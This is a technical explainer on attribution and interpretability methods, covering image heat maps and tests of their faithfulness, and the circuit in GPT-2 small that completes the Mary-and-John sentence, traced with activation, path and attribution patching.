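The theorem also leaves several uses of attribution intact. It does not cover the gradient, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes perfectly. If the model is linear, all the methods recover its behaviour. An occlusion score is still the exact result of one experiment. A complete attribution can still be used to divide the change from the baseline among the inputs, provided nobody treats it as a forecast.

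Another misreading is to take a high score as evidence that a measurement is linked to the outcome in the world outside the model. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading has no statistical association with the signal, yet every method discussed here gives it credit. *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats the crediting of such "suppressor variables" as a defect of attribution methods. But the score is right as a description of what the model computed, because the model does use the second sensor.

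### Theories that cover many methods at once

*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reviews the mathematical work on these methods. It sorts them into seven families by their original formulas, then describes seven ways researchers have rewritten methods from different families in a common form. The most informative common form splits the output into the baseline value, an effect of each input alone, and a joint effect for each group of inputs. Fourteen methods then differ only in how they assign these effects to the inputs. For example, occlusion gives the whole joint effect to every input in the group, while Shapley values divide it equally among them.

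We can calculate these effects from the four runs of the two-neuron network. In h₁, the effect of x₁ alone is 1, that of x₂ alone is 0, and the joint effect is 1. In h₂, the same three effects are 0, 1 and −1. The two joint effects cancel, so occlusion and Shapley values agree on this network. Without h₂, the joint effect would be 1, and occlusion would count it twice.

Of the fourteen methods, six distribute every effect completely and only to the inputs involved. These include Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, but not occlusion, gradient times input or relevance propagation. Deng and colleagues recommend methods based on Shapley values, partly for this reason and partly because Shapley values fit into five of the seven common forms. The first reason is good if the aim is to divide the output fairly, but it doesn't help with predicting the effect of a small change, where the theorem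 of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to precisely the complete methods. The second reason is weak, since the number of ways to rewrite a formula does not show that it matches a network's computation. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that the existing principles can be used to identify an unfaithful method, but not to prove that a method is faithful, even if it satisfies all of them.

*Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer theory that compares the backward calculations. It treats a backward pass as a game in which two players start at the output and move towards the inputs. In the game behind Shapley values, by contrast, the players are the inputs, and the game does not involve the interior of the network.

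In the version of the game that yields the gradient, the player to move can stop at a neuron or continue through it. The player gains by continuing only if the neuron is active, so at (1, 1) play continues through h₁ and stops at h₂. Chance picks the next unit with probability proportional to the size of its weight, and the path's value is multiplied by the sum of those sizes. From y, play reaches h₁ with probability ½ and a factor of 2. From h₁, it reaches x₁ with probability ⅔ and x₂ with probability ⅓, each with a factor of 3. Multiplying along each path gives 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which together form the gradient. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent, and a path that reaches an input on the opponent's turn counts with a minus sign.

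In the other version, the players choose the route themselves, in proportion to what each unit contributed in the forward pass. This reproduces a family of relevance rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. The simplest rule uses only the positive contributions. Under this rule, the route from h₁ leads to x₁ two thirds of the time and to x₂ one third of the time, which divides the output of 2 into (4/3, 2/3).

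The game also leads to new methods. A temperature, like the one used in sampling text, controls how strongly the players favour the largest contribution. Lowering it from 1 to ½ squares the contributions before they are compared, so the odds in h₁ change from 2:1 to 4:1 and the scores become (1.6, 0.4). *Playing the Network Backward* reports that, on an image transformer, low-temperature settings placed more of the credit on the labelled object than any rival method, although older relevance rules did better when tested by deleting the highest-scoring pixels. The exact results hold for ReLU networks, and for transformers only if the attention weights and normalisation are fixed at their values in the forward pass. Even in these cases, the network does not determine the rules of the game, so choosing them still means choosing an attribution method.

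## An image classifier: heat maps and tests of them

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a classifier 150,528 inputs, because each of its 50,176 pixels has three numbers, for red, green and blue. An input attribution method scores each input. Software then combines the three scores for each pixel into one and shows it as a colour over the image. Researchers call the result a heat map or saliency map.

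A heat map is meant to show which parts of an image the classifier used to reach its label. It does not show what about those parts mattered. If the map is bright on a horse's back, the classifier may have used the animal's outline, the colour of its coat or the saddle. The meaning of a bright pixel also depends on the method used to make the map. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of map for a network that plays the Atari game Breakout. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the ball, while the gradient was largest just beside it, at the places where moving the ball would have changed the network's scores most.

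*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) sets three requirements for a good heat map. It should highlight the pixels the classifier relies on, fall on the object and not the background, and change when a different label is being explained. The first two requirements conflict whenever the classifier relies on the background.

### Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation

Most of the classifiers in this section are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one activation at each position. The activations from one filter form a grid called a feature map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs in the image.

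Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, scores regions by using the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. For a chosen label with logit y, it first averages the gradient of y over all Z positions in each feature map Aₖ. It then adds up the feature maps, weighted by these averages, and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

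Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A position where their activations are 4 and 1 scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A position where the activations are 1 and 5 scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which becomes 0.

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last layer's grid was only 14 by 14, so the software stretches the map to fit the photograph. The map is blurry because each score covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels on a 224-pixel image, but it changes with the label. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights only the cat for "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer".

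Guided backpropagation gives much sharper pictures. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced it to visualise what the higher layers of a network respond to. It computes the gradient as usual, except that each ReLU also discards any negative value arriving from the layer above. Suppose the output of the two-neuron network in the previous section is changed to h₁ − h₂. At the input (0.2, 1), both neurons are active and the output equals 4x₁ − 1, so the gradient is (4, 0). Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal to h₂ and returns (2, 1), which gives x₂ a nonzero value even though a small change in x₂ doesn't affect the output.

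Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical pictures for the cat and the dog. They multiplied its output by Grad-CAM's to get a finely detailed map that highlighted the right animal, and called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

### The horse photographs

The best-known success of heat maps involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC photographs, a deep convolutional network and a Fisher-vector model. The Fisher-vector model is an older design that summarises hand-designed measurements of small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two had almost the same average precision for horses, 81.6 percent for the deep network and 80.5 percent for the Fisher-vector model.

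Relevance propagation, which works on both designs, gave very different maps for the two models. On one photograph, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector model's map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a photographer's copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in nearly a decade of using the collection.

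The researchers then removed the tag from the images. The Fisher-vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector model labelled the picture "horse". These edits confirmed that the Fisher-vector model relied on the tag, which the heat map had only suggested.

The deep network had also learned a shortcut, using smooth padding at the edges of an image as evidence for "aeroplane". It required square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. Aeroplane photographs mostly have plain sky at the edges, so their padding was smooth. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this shortcut when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes, but found it with a program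 that computes heat maps for the whole collection and groups similar ones.

Deep networks can also rely on the tag. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a deep network to distinguish PASCAL VOC's horse photographs from ImageNet pictures, and the network's heat maps highlighted the watermarks, as well as bars, grids and fences.

### Randomising the weights

A heat map may fall on a horse because the network recognised the horse, or because the method highlights prominent shapes in any picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test to distinguish these cases in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each stage they recomputed the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. If a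 map depends on what the network learned, it should change.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, while those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same throughout. For another network, which estimated children's ages from hand X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable pictures whether the weights were trained or entirely random. The pictures also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

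With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after many stages, because both methods multiply by the input, which still contains the bird. But the signs of the scores changed almost at once, and the rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero, which someone looking only at the size of the scores would have missed.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95 percent of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and its heat map would look reasonable to anyone who did not know the labels had been shuffled.

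Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that noisy maps score well on the weight test. A method that returned random dots would produce a completely different map after each stage and so get a perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look rather like noise, which may be partly why they do well on the test.

They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves some of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after the randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer and add them back in, much like a transformer's residual stream. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in one such network, ResNet-34, the new logits still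 correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same.

The choice of images also affects the test results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. With these images, guided backpropagation passed: it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for one with random weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how the weights are randomised.

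Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to randomisation at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right. Their argument about intact lower layers does not apply to the X-ray network, because every weight in it was random. A doctor could not have used those maps to tell a trained model from an untrained one. But the two-object pictures show that guided backpropagation can carry some information about a model, even if a picture of a single object does not reveal it.

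### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether the classifier fails. The usual version, called deletion, removes pixels from the highest score down and records how the label's probability falls. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order.

But a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average colour. A ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent. But new networks trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.5 percent, so most of the information needed for the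 task was still there.

They therefore proposed "remove and retrain", or ROAR. For each method, they computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked pixels, trained networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy. Accuracy should fall further when the map is better. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, at five levels of pixel replacement, and repeated the tests with a version that kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. This produced 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all.

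| How pixels were ranked | ImageNet accuracy after removing the top 90% and retraining |
|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.4% |
| Random order | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |

Gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random. VarGrad, which computes the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image and takes the variance at each pixel, did far better.

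Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a reason to distrust this ranking. Without using any map, they removed 90 percent of each picture in a collection of bird photographs and retrained networks on the results. The networks reached 62 percent accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 5 percent when they formed a single random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that a network can fill in scattered gaps, but it can't recover a bird hidden by a large block. The test therefore favours maps whose high scores form solid patches.

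To confirm this, they blurred the maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another simple smoothing operation improved it in 74. ROAD, a later variant designed to remove other biases from the test, had the same problem. This effect may partly explain VarGrad's large lead, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad tended to remove whole objects.

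A more basic limitation is that ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which is different from the network whose map is being tested. If someone removed the tag from every horse photograph and retrained the Fisher-vector model, the new model could learn to recognise the riders and hurdles instead, and its accuracy might barely fall. A map that had correctly identified the tag would then score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can hide a drop in accuracy, so they tested several levels of removal.

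The test therefore uses either the original network on unfamiliar images or, after retraining, a different network. The choice affects the results. When Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image with blurred copies and did not retrain the network, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed both the gradient and Integrated Gradients, whereas it ranks below both in the table.

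### Cues that nobody suspects

The horse case suggests that heat maps can reveal a shortcut nobody was looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85 percent of the time. For comparison, they trained normal models that ignored the cues.

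When an image contained the tag, the maps generally highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 for the gradient and 0.81 for guided backpropagation, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal models that did not use it, with similarities of 0.56 and 0.61, so a user who saw the tag highlighted could not conclude that the model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

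The researchers also compared maps for images without the tag, which are what a user would see if they didn't know what to look for. With guided backpropagation, the faulty and normal models' maps had a similarity of 0.75, so little would seem wrong. The gradient maps differed more, with a similarity of only 0.37, but someone checking a single model has no normal version to compare it with.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among participants who had no warning about possible shortcuts, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 without any explanation and 3 with heat maps. The maps seem to have raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the model. Among those who had a warning, the medians were also 4 and 3, but the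 difference was not statistically significant. The median fell to 2 only among people who had the warning and saw a different kind of explanation, which scores how much a model depends on named concepts such as "stripes".

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The horse case is an example, but the shortcut was easier to find because Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at photographs that contained the tag, and the tag was a visible object in a fixed corner. Grouping the heat maps for a whole collection makes it more likely that someone will see such images, which is how researchers found the aeroplane padding. Grouping would not help with a cue that heat maps cannot show.

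### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still lack a list of correct scores to compare heat maps with, so many use outlines of the labelled object instead. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that this penalises a faithful map whenever the classifier relies on the object's surroundings. Similarly, Akter et al. (2026) argue in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that if new training makes a medical classifier's heat maps overlap better with tumours, this does not by itself show that the classifier relies more on the tumours.

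Deletion and insertion without retraining remain the most common tests of faithfulness, despite the problem of unfamiliar images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, warns that these tests are sensitive to the size of the removed patches, to what replaces them, and to whether one tracks the predicted or the true label. The tests can also fail to penalise a map that highlights too much. In an example from *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026), one map marked only the relevant area and another marked much more. Their insertion scores were 0.981 and 0.986, and both had a deletion score of 0.118.

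Measures of whether a map responds to the chosen label have weaknesses too. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) criticises one that assumes most pixels score zero, which is often untrue of maps for transformers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that researchers have measured faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways. One checks only whether the scores add up to the change in the output, a test that any complete method passes automatically.

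Researchers have usually responded by running more tests. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* compares 15 methods on nine measures, using three image collections and two kinds of network. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) tests maps for models that label every pixel of an image. It reports a trade-off between faithfulness and stability under small changes to the input, which people could not have discovered by looking at the maps.

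Some of the older tests are now also routine in applied work. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) checks its Grad-CAM maps with deletion and insertion on 200 images, using a random ranking for comparison. It also randomises the network's last stages and reports that the maps then lose all resemblance to the hand. Binder and colleagues recommended this simple yes-or-no use of the weight test.

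Another approach is to build images whose parts can be removed without leaving a grey hole. *ConEx* (2026) uses FunnyBirds, a benchmark with 500 pictures of artificial birds in 50 classes. Researchers can remove a bird's beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail and measure how much each part matters to the classifier. This comes closer to a correct answer than the other tests do, but a method that finds the right part of an artificial bird may still fail on an X-ray.

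## GPT-2 and the sentence about Mary and John: crediting attention heads

Changing a name in a sentence produces another ordinary sentence, so researchers can run a language model on two nearly identical prompts, copy activations from one run into the other, and find which parts of the network account for the difference in output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this idea to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected word, "Mary", is the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification.

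GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues traced the answer to 26 of these 144 heads and worked out what each group does. Researchers call such a set of parts and the connections between them a circuit.

### The gap between "Mary" and "John"

The quantity to explain is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 similar prompts with various names, places and objects, the average gap between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3 percent of the prompts, but this compares only the two names. Among all the words in the vocabulary, the right name had an average probability of only 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured the same model's accuracy at 79.7 percent.

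In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda lists several things GPT-2 probably has to work out before it can answer, such as that the text is English and that the next word should be a name. These favour "Mary" and "John" equally, so they cancel out of the gap. But "John" is the more common word and starts with an advantage of about 1, which does not cancel. Researchers remove this bias by averaging over pairs of prompts in which the names swap roles.

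### The logit lens

The simplest way to examine a forward pass partway through is to multiply the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as in the Miles Davis example. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right type, and the later ones moved gradually towards the final prediction. One test prompt mentioned what people mean when they "say plasma" and then repeated the phrase "when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the last few layers, even though it could be copied from the prompt.

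A network need not be readable in this way. It could rotate its vectors in every layer and undo the rotations at the end, which would leave its predictions unchanged but make the logit lens useless. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable for two other families of models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. For one GPT-Neo model, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens, which trains a separate translation for each layer, did give interpretable predictions before that layer.

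A lens can show at which layer "Mary" overtakes "John", but not which heads caused it.

### Direct logit attribution

The final residual stream is a sum, so the gap can be split among the parts that wrote to it. For a head whose output at the last position is the vector o, the share is

contribution = o · (u_Mary − u_John) / s

Here u_Mary and u_John are the two names' rows in the unembedding matrix, and s is the number the final normalisation divides by, fixed at its value in the run. If o has a dot product of 30 with u_Mary and 12 with u_John, and s is 9, the head adds (30 − 12) / 9 = 2 to the gap.

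Wang and colleagues used a version of this without the normalisation to check what certain late heads do. The more these heads attended to a name, the more their output added to that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. This suggests that the heads copy names, but it doesn't explain why they attend to "Mary" rather than "John", which depends on what earlier heads wrote into the residual stream.

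### Activation patching

To find those earlier heads, a researcher has to change something and rerun the network. Activation patching does this with a clean prompt and a corrupted one. In Nanda's example, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so the answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores its activations, then overwrites one activation with its clean value during a run on the corrupted prompt and lets the network compute everything that depends on it.

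The usual score measures how much of the clean behaviour comes back:

score = (patched gap − corrupted gap) / (clean gap − corrupted gap)

Suppose the gap is 3.5 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1.25 in the patched run. The score is 2.25 / 4.5 = 0.5, so the patch restores half the effect.

A patch can score 0.5 without transferring half the information. If the two prompts mirror each other, with gaps of 3.5 and −3.5, a patch that only erased all the network's information about the names would bring the gap to 0, which is halfway between the two and so also scores 0.5.

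Nanda patched the whole residual stream at one position and one layer at a time. In the early layers, only patching the stream at the second "John" restored the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect shifted to the last word of the prompt without appearing at the words in between. The experiment locates the information about who is giving the bag, but it does not show what the network computes from it. It also cannot show how the network predicts that the next word is a name, because a name should come next in both prompts.

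The direction of the patch also matters, because clean-to-corrupted patching finds parts that are sufficient for the answer, while corrupted-to-clean patching finds parts that are necessary. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. Copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run restores the answer, but copying one head's corrupted output into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still works. If the answer needs both heads, the first patch fails to restore the answer and the second breaks it.

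Activation patching has other names, including causal tracing, which is common in work on how models recall facts (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Zhang and Nanda (2024, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*) compared several ways of corrupting the prompt and of measuring the result, and recommended the logit gap as the measure.

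### Path patching

If someone patches a head in layer 3, every later layer reads the changed stream, so the score mixes the head's direct effect with everything other heads do in response. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure the effect of one head on one chosen receiver, which can be the final logits or the query, key or value of a later head. Their second prompt keeps the sentence but uses three unrelated names, so that it has no right answer. The procedure has three stages:

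1. Run both prompts and store all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt with the sending head's output taken from the other prompt and every other head frozen at its original output. Recompute the MLPs and normalisations, and record what reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, recompute everything after it, and measure the gap.

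A large drop in the gap means the path from sender to receiver matters. Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts for each path.

### The circuit

Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had the largest positive effect on the logits. At the last position, these "name movers" gave an average of 59 percent of their attention to the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Two other late heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that this limits the loss when the model is wrong.

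The name movers' queries depend on four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 (S stands for the subject, "John"). These heads read from the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to both occurrences of the name. Using patching, Nanda also found that information moves from the second "John" to the last word in these two layers.

Earlier heads detect that "John" is repeated. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first. Induction heads detect the repeat less directly. In a text of the form A B … A, a previous-token head records at B that A came just before it, and an induction head at the second A uses this record to attend to B. Induction heads usually help to predict that B will come next, but here their output points to the first "John".

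| Group | Heads (layer.head, counting from 0) | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect the repeated name |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect it through the marked word |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
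| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the copied name |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers fail |

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid or its position. Wang and colleagues tested these separately by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the outputs carried the right name but the wrong position, the gap between "Mary" and "John" fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". When the position was right and the name was random, the gap fell only to 2.45. Both signals affect the prediction, but position has the larger effect. Adding words before the sentence made no difference, which suggests that the heads encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John" and not their absolute positions.

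To test the whole circuit, the researchers kept these heads active at the positions where they act and replaced every other head's output with its average over the three-name prompts. The average contains what those prompts share, such as the grammar, but not which name is repeated. With these replacements, the gap was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of it.

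If, on this account, GPT-2 rejects "John" because the name occurs twice, then repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Adding an extra "John" there instead lowered the rate to 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result is still good evidence that the model relies on repetition.

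The circuit did less well on other tests. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, came within 0.1 of the full model's gap. This was closer than the full circuit came, even though the smaller one lacked heads that the model uses. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Some produced a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original gap, and they mixed heads from several groups in ways nobody could interpret. The account also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model score the wrong name higher.

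### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5 percent because other heads changed their behavior. Some that had contributed little began to copy the right name, the negative heads subtracted less, and one of them began to add to the gap. The researchers chose the eight strongest replacements that did not already belong to another group and called them backup name movers. Only four of the eight behave much like the originals in an undamaged run.

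Like the silent neuron in the two-neuron network, the backup heads distort any score based on removal. Suppose head A adds 2 to the gap, and head B adds 1.9 if A is removed and nothing otherwise. Removing A alone lowers the gap by 0.1, and removing B alone changes nothing. Both heads look unimportant, although A produced the answer and removing both would lower the gap by 2.

Direct logit attribution avoids this problem because it removes nothing, and path patching avoids it by freezing the other heads. A head with a large direct contribution and a small removal score probably has a backup. Finding the backup requires removing heads in groups, and the number of possible groups doubles with each additional head.

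Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards having spares. Nanda mentions anecdotal evidence that models trained without dropout also have backups, though fewer, so dropout may not be the whole explanation.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every activation it tests. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Nanda proposed attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates the effects of all the patches at once.

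Let m(a) be the gap in the corrupted run when one activation is set to a and everything after it is recomputed. Activation patching measures m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupted). If m is close to a straight line between the two values, its slope at the corrupted value is enough to estimate the change:

m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupted) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

A forward pass on the clean prompt gives a_clean for every activation in the network, and one on the corrupted prompt gives a_corrupted. One backward pass from the gap then gives every slope, after which each estimate takes only a subtraction and a dot product. For the largest GPT-2, testing each of 1,200 heads at each of 100 positions would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, a 30,000-fold reduction.

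The formula is gradient times input, except that it multiplies by the difference from a baseline and applies to activations inside the network. It therefore shares the weakness of estimating the effect of a large change from the slope at the starting point. Nanda found the estimates good for the outputs of individual heads but bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP, where a patch makes a large change.

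Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important parts. One occurs when attention is saturated. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words whose scores differ by 6, so the leading word gets 99.8 percent. At that point, the slope of the leading word's weight with respect to the score difference is about 0.0025. If a patch changes the difference from 6 to −6, attribution patching predicts that the weight will fall by 0.03, but it actually falls by 0.995. To correct this, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the slope only for what comes after it.

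The other failure occurs when a part's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If they are 2 and −1.8, the true total is 0.2. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by a tenth gives −1.98, which reduces the estimated total to 0.02. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They use even the improved scores only to shortlist parts to check with real patches.

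### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps Nanda's formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's value back through the network. Three rules are enough for GPT-2. The method treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, treats each neuron's nonlinear function as multiplication by the ratio of its output to its input, and uses the ordinary gradient for linear steps. The ratio would equal the slope for an active ReLU, but GPT-2's neurons use a smooth curve for which the two differ.

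The cost is still two forward passes and one backward pass. On 100 pairs of prompts about two people and a gift, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how well each method's scores correlated with those from real activation patching:

| Part patched | GPT-2 small, attribution patching | GPT-2 small, RelP | Qwen2-7B, attribution patching | Qwen2-7B, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
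| Attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP improves on attribution patching most where attribution patching was least accurate. For GPT-2's attention outputs, which make up the Mary-and-John circuit, RelP is slightly worse than attribution patching. It is also much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested, than on GPT-2. Because RelP is meant to approximate activation patching, it would still miss backup heads, as activation patching does, even if the two methods' results correlated perfectly.

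### How firm is the 87 percent?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test of the whole circuit with small changes to the procedure. The recovered share fell when they replaced activations outside the circuit with those from a single other prompt instead of an average. It also fell when they replaced these activations at every position, including those where the circuit's heads operate.

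Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges, each linking what one part of the model writes to what a particular later part reads, but they had tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the edges outside the circuit, at the specified positions, the median share rose well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. This result is awkward because this version of the test comes closest to the original hypothesis.

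The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Averaging the gaps and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98 percent, while averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 538 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first, which hides how much the prompts vary. Miller and colleagues found that on a few individual prompts the circuit's gap was tens of thousands of percent of the model's, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single sentences.

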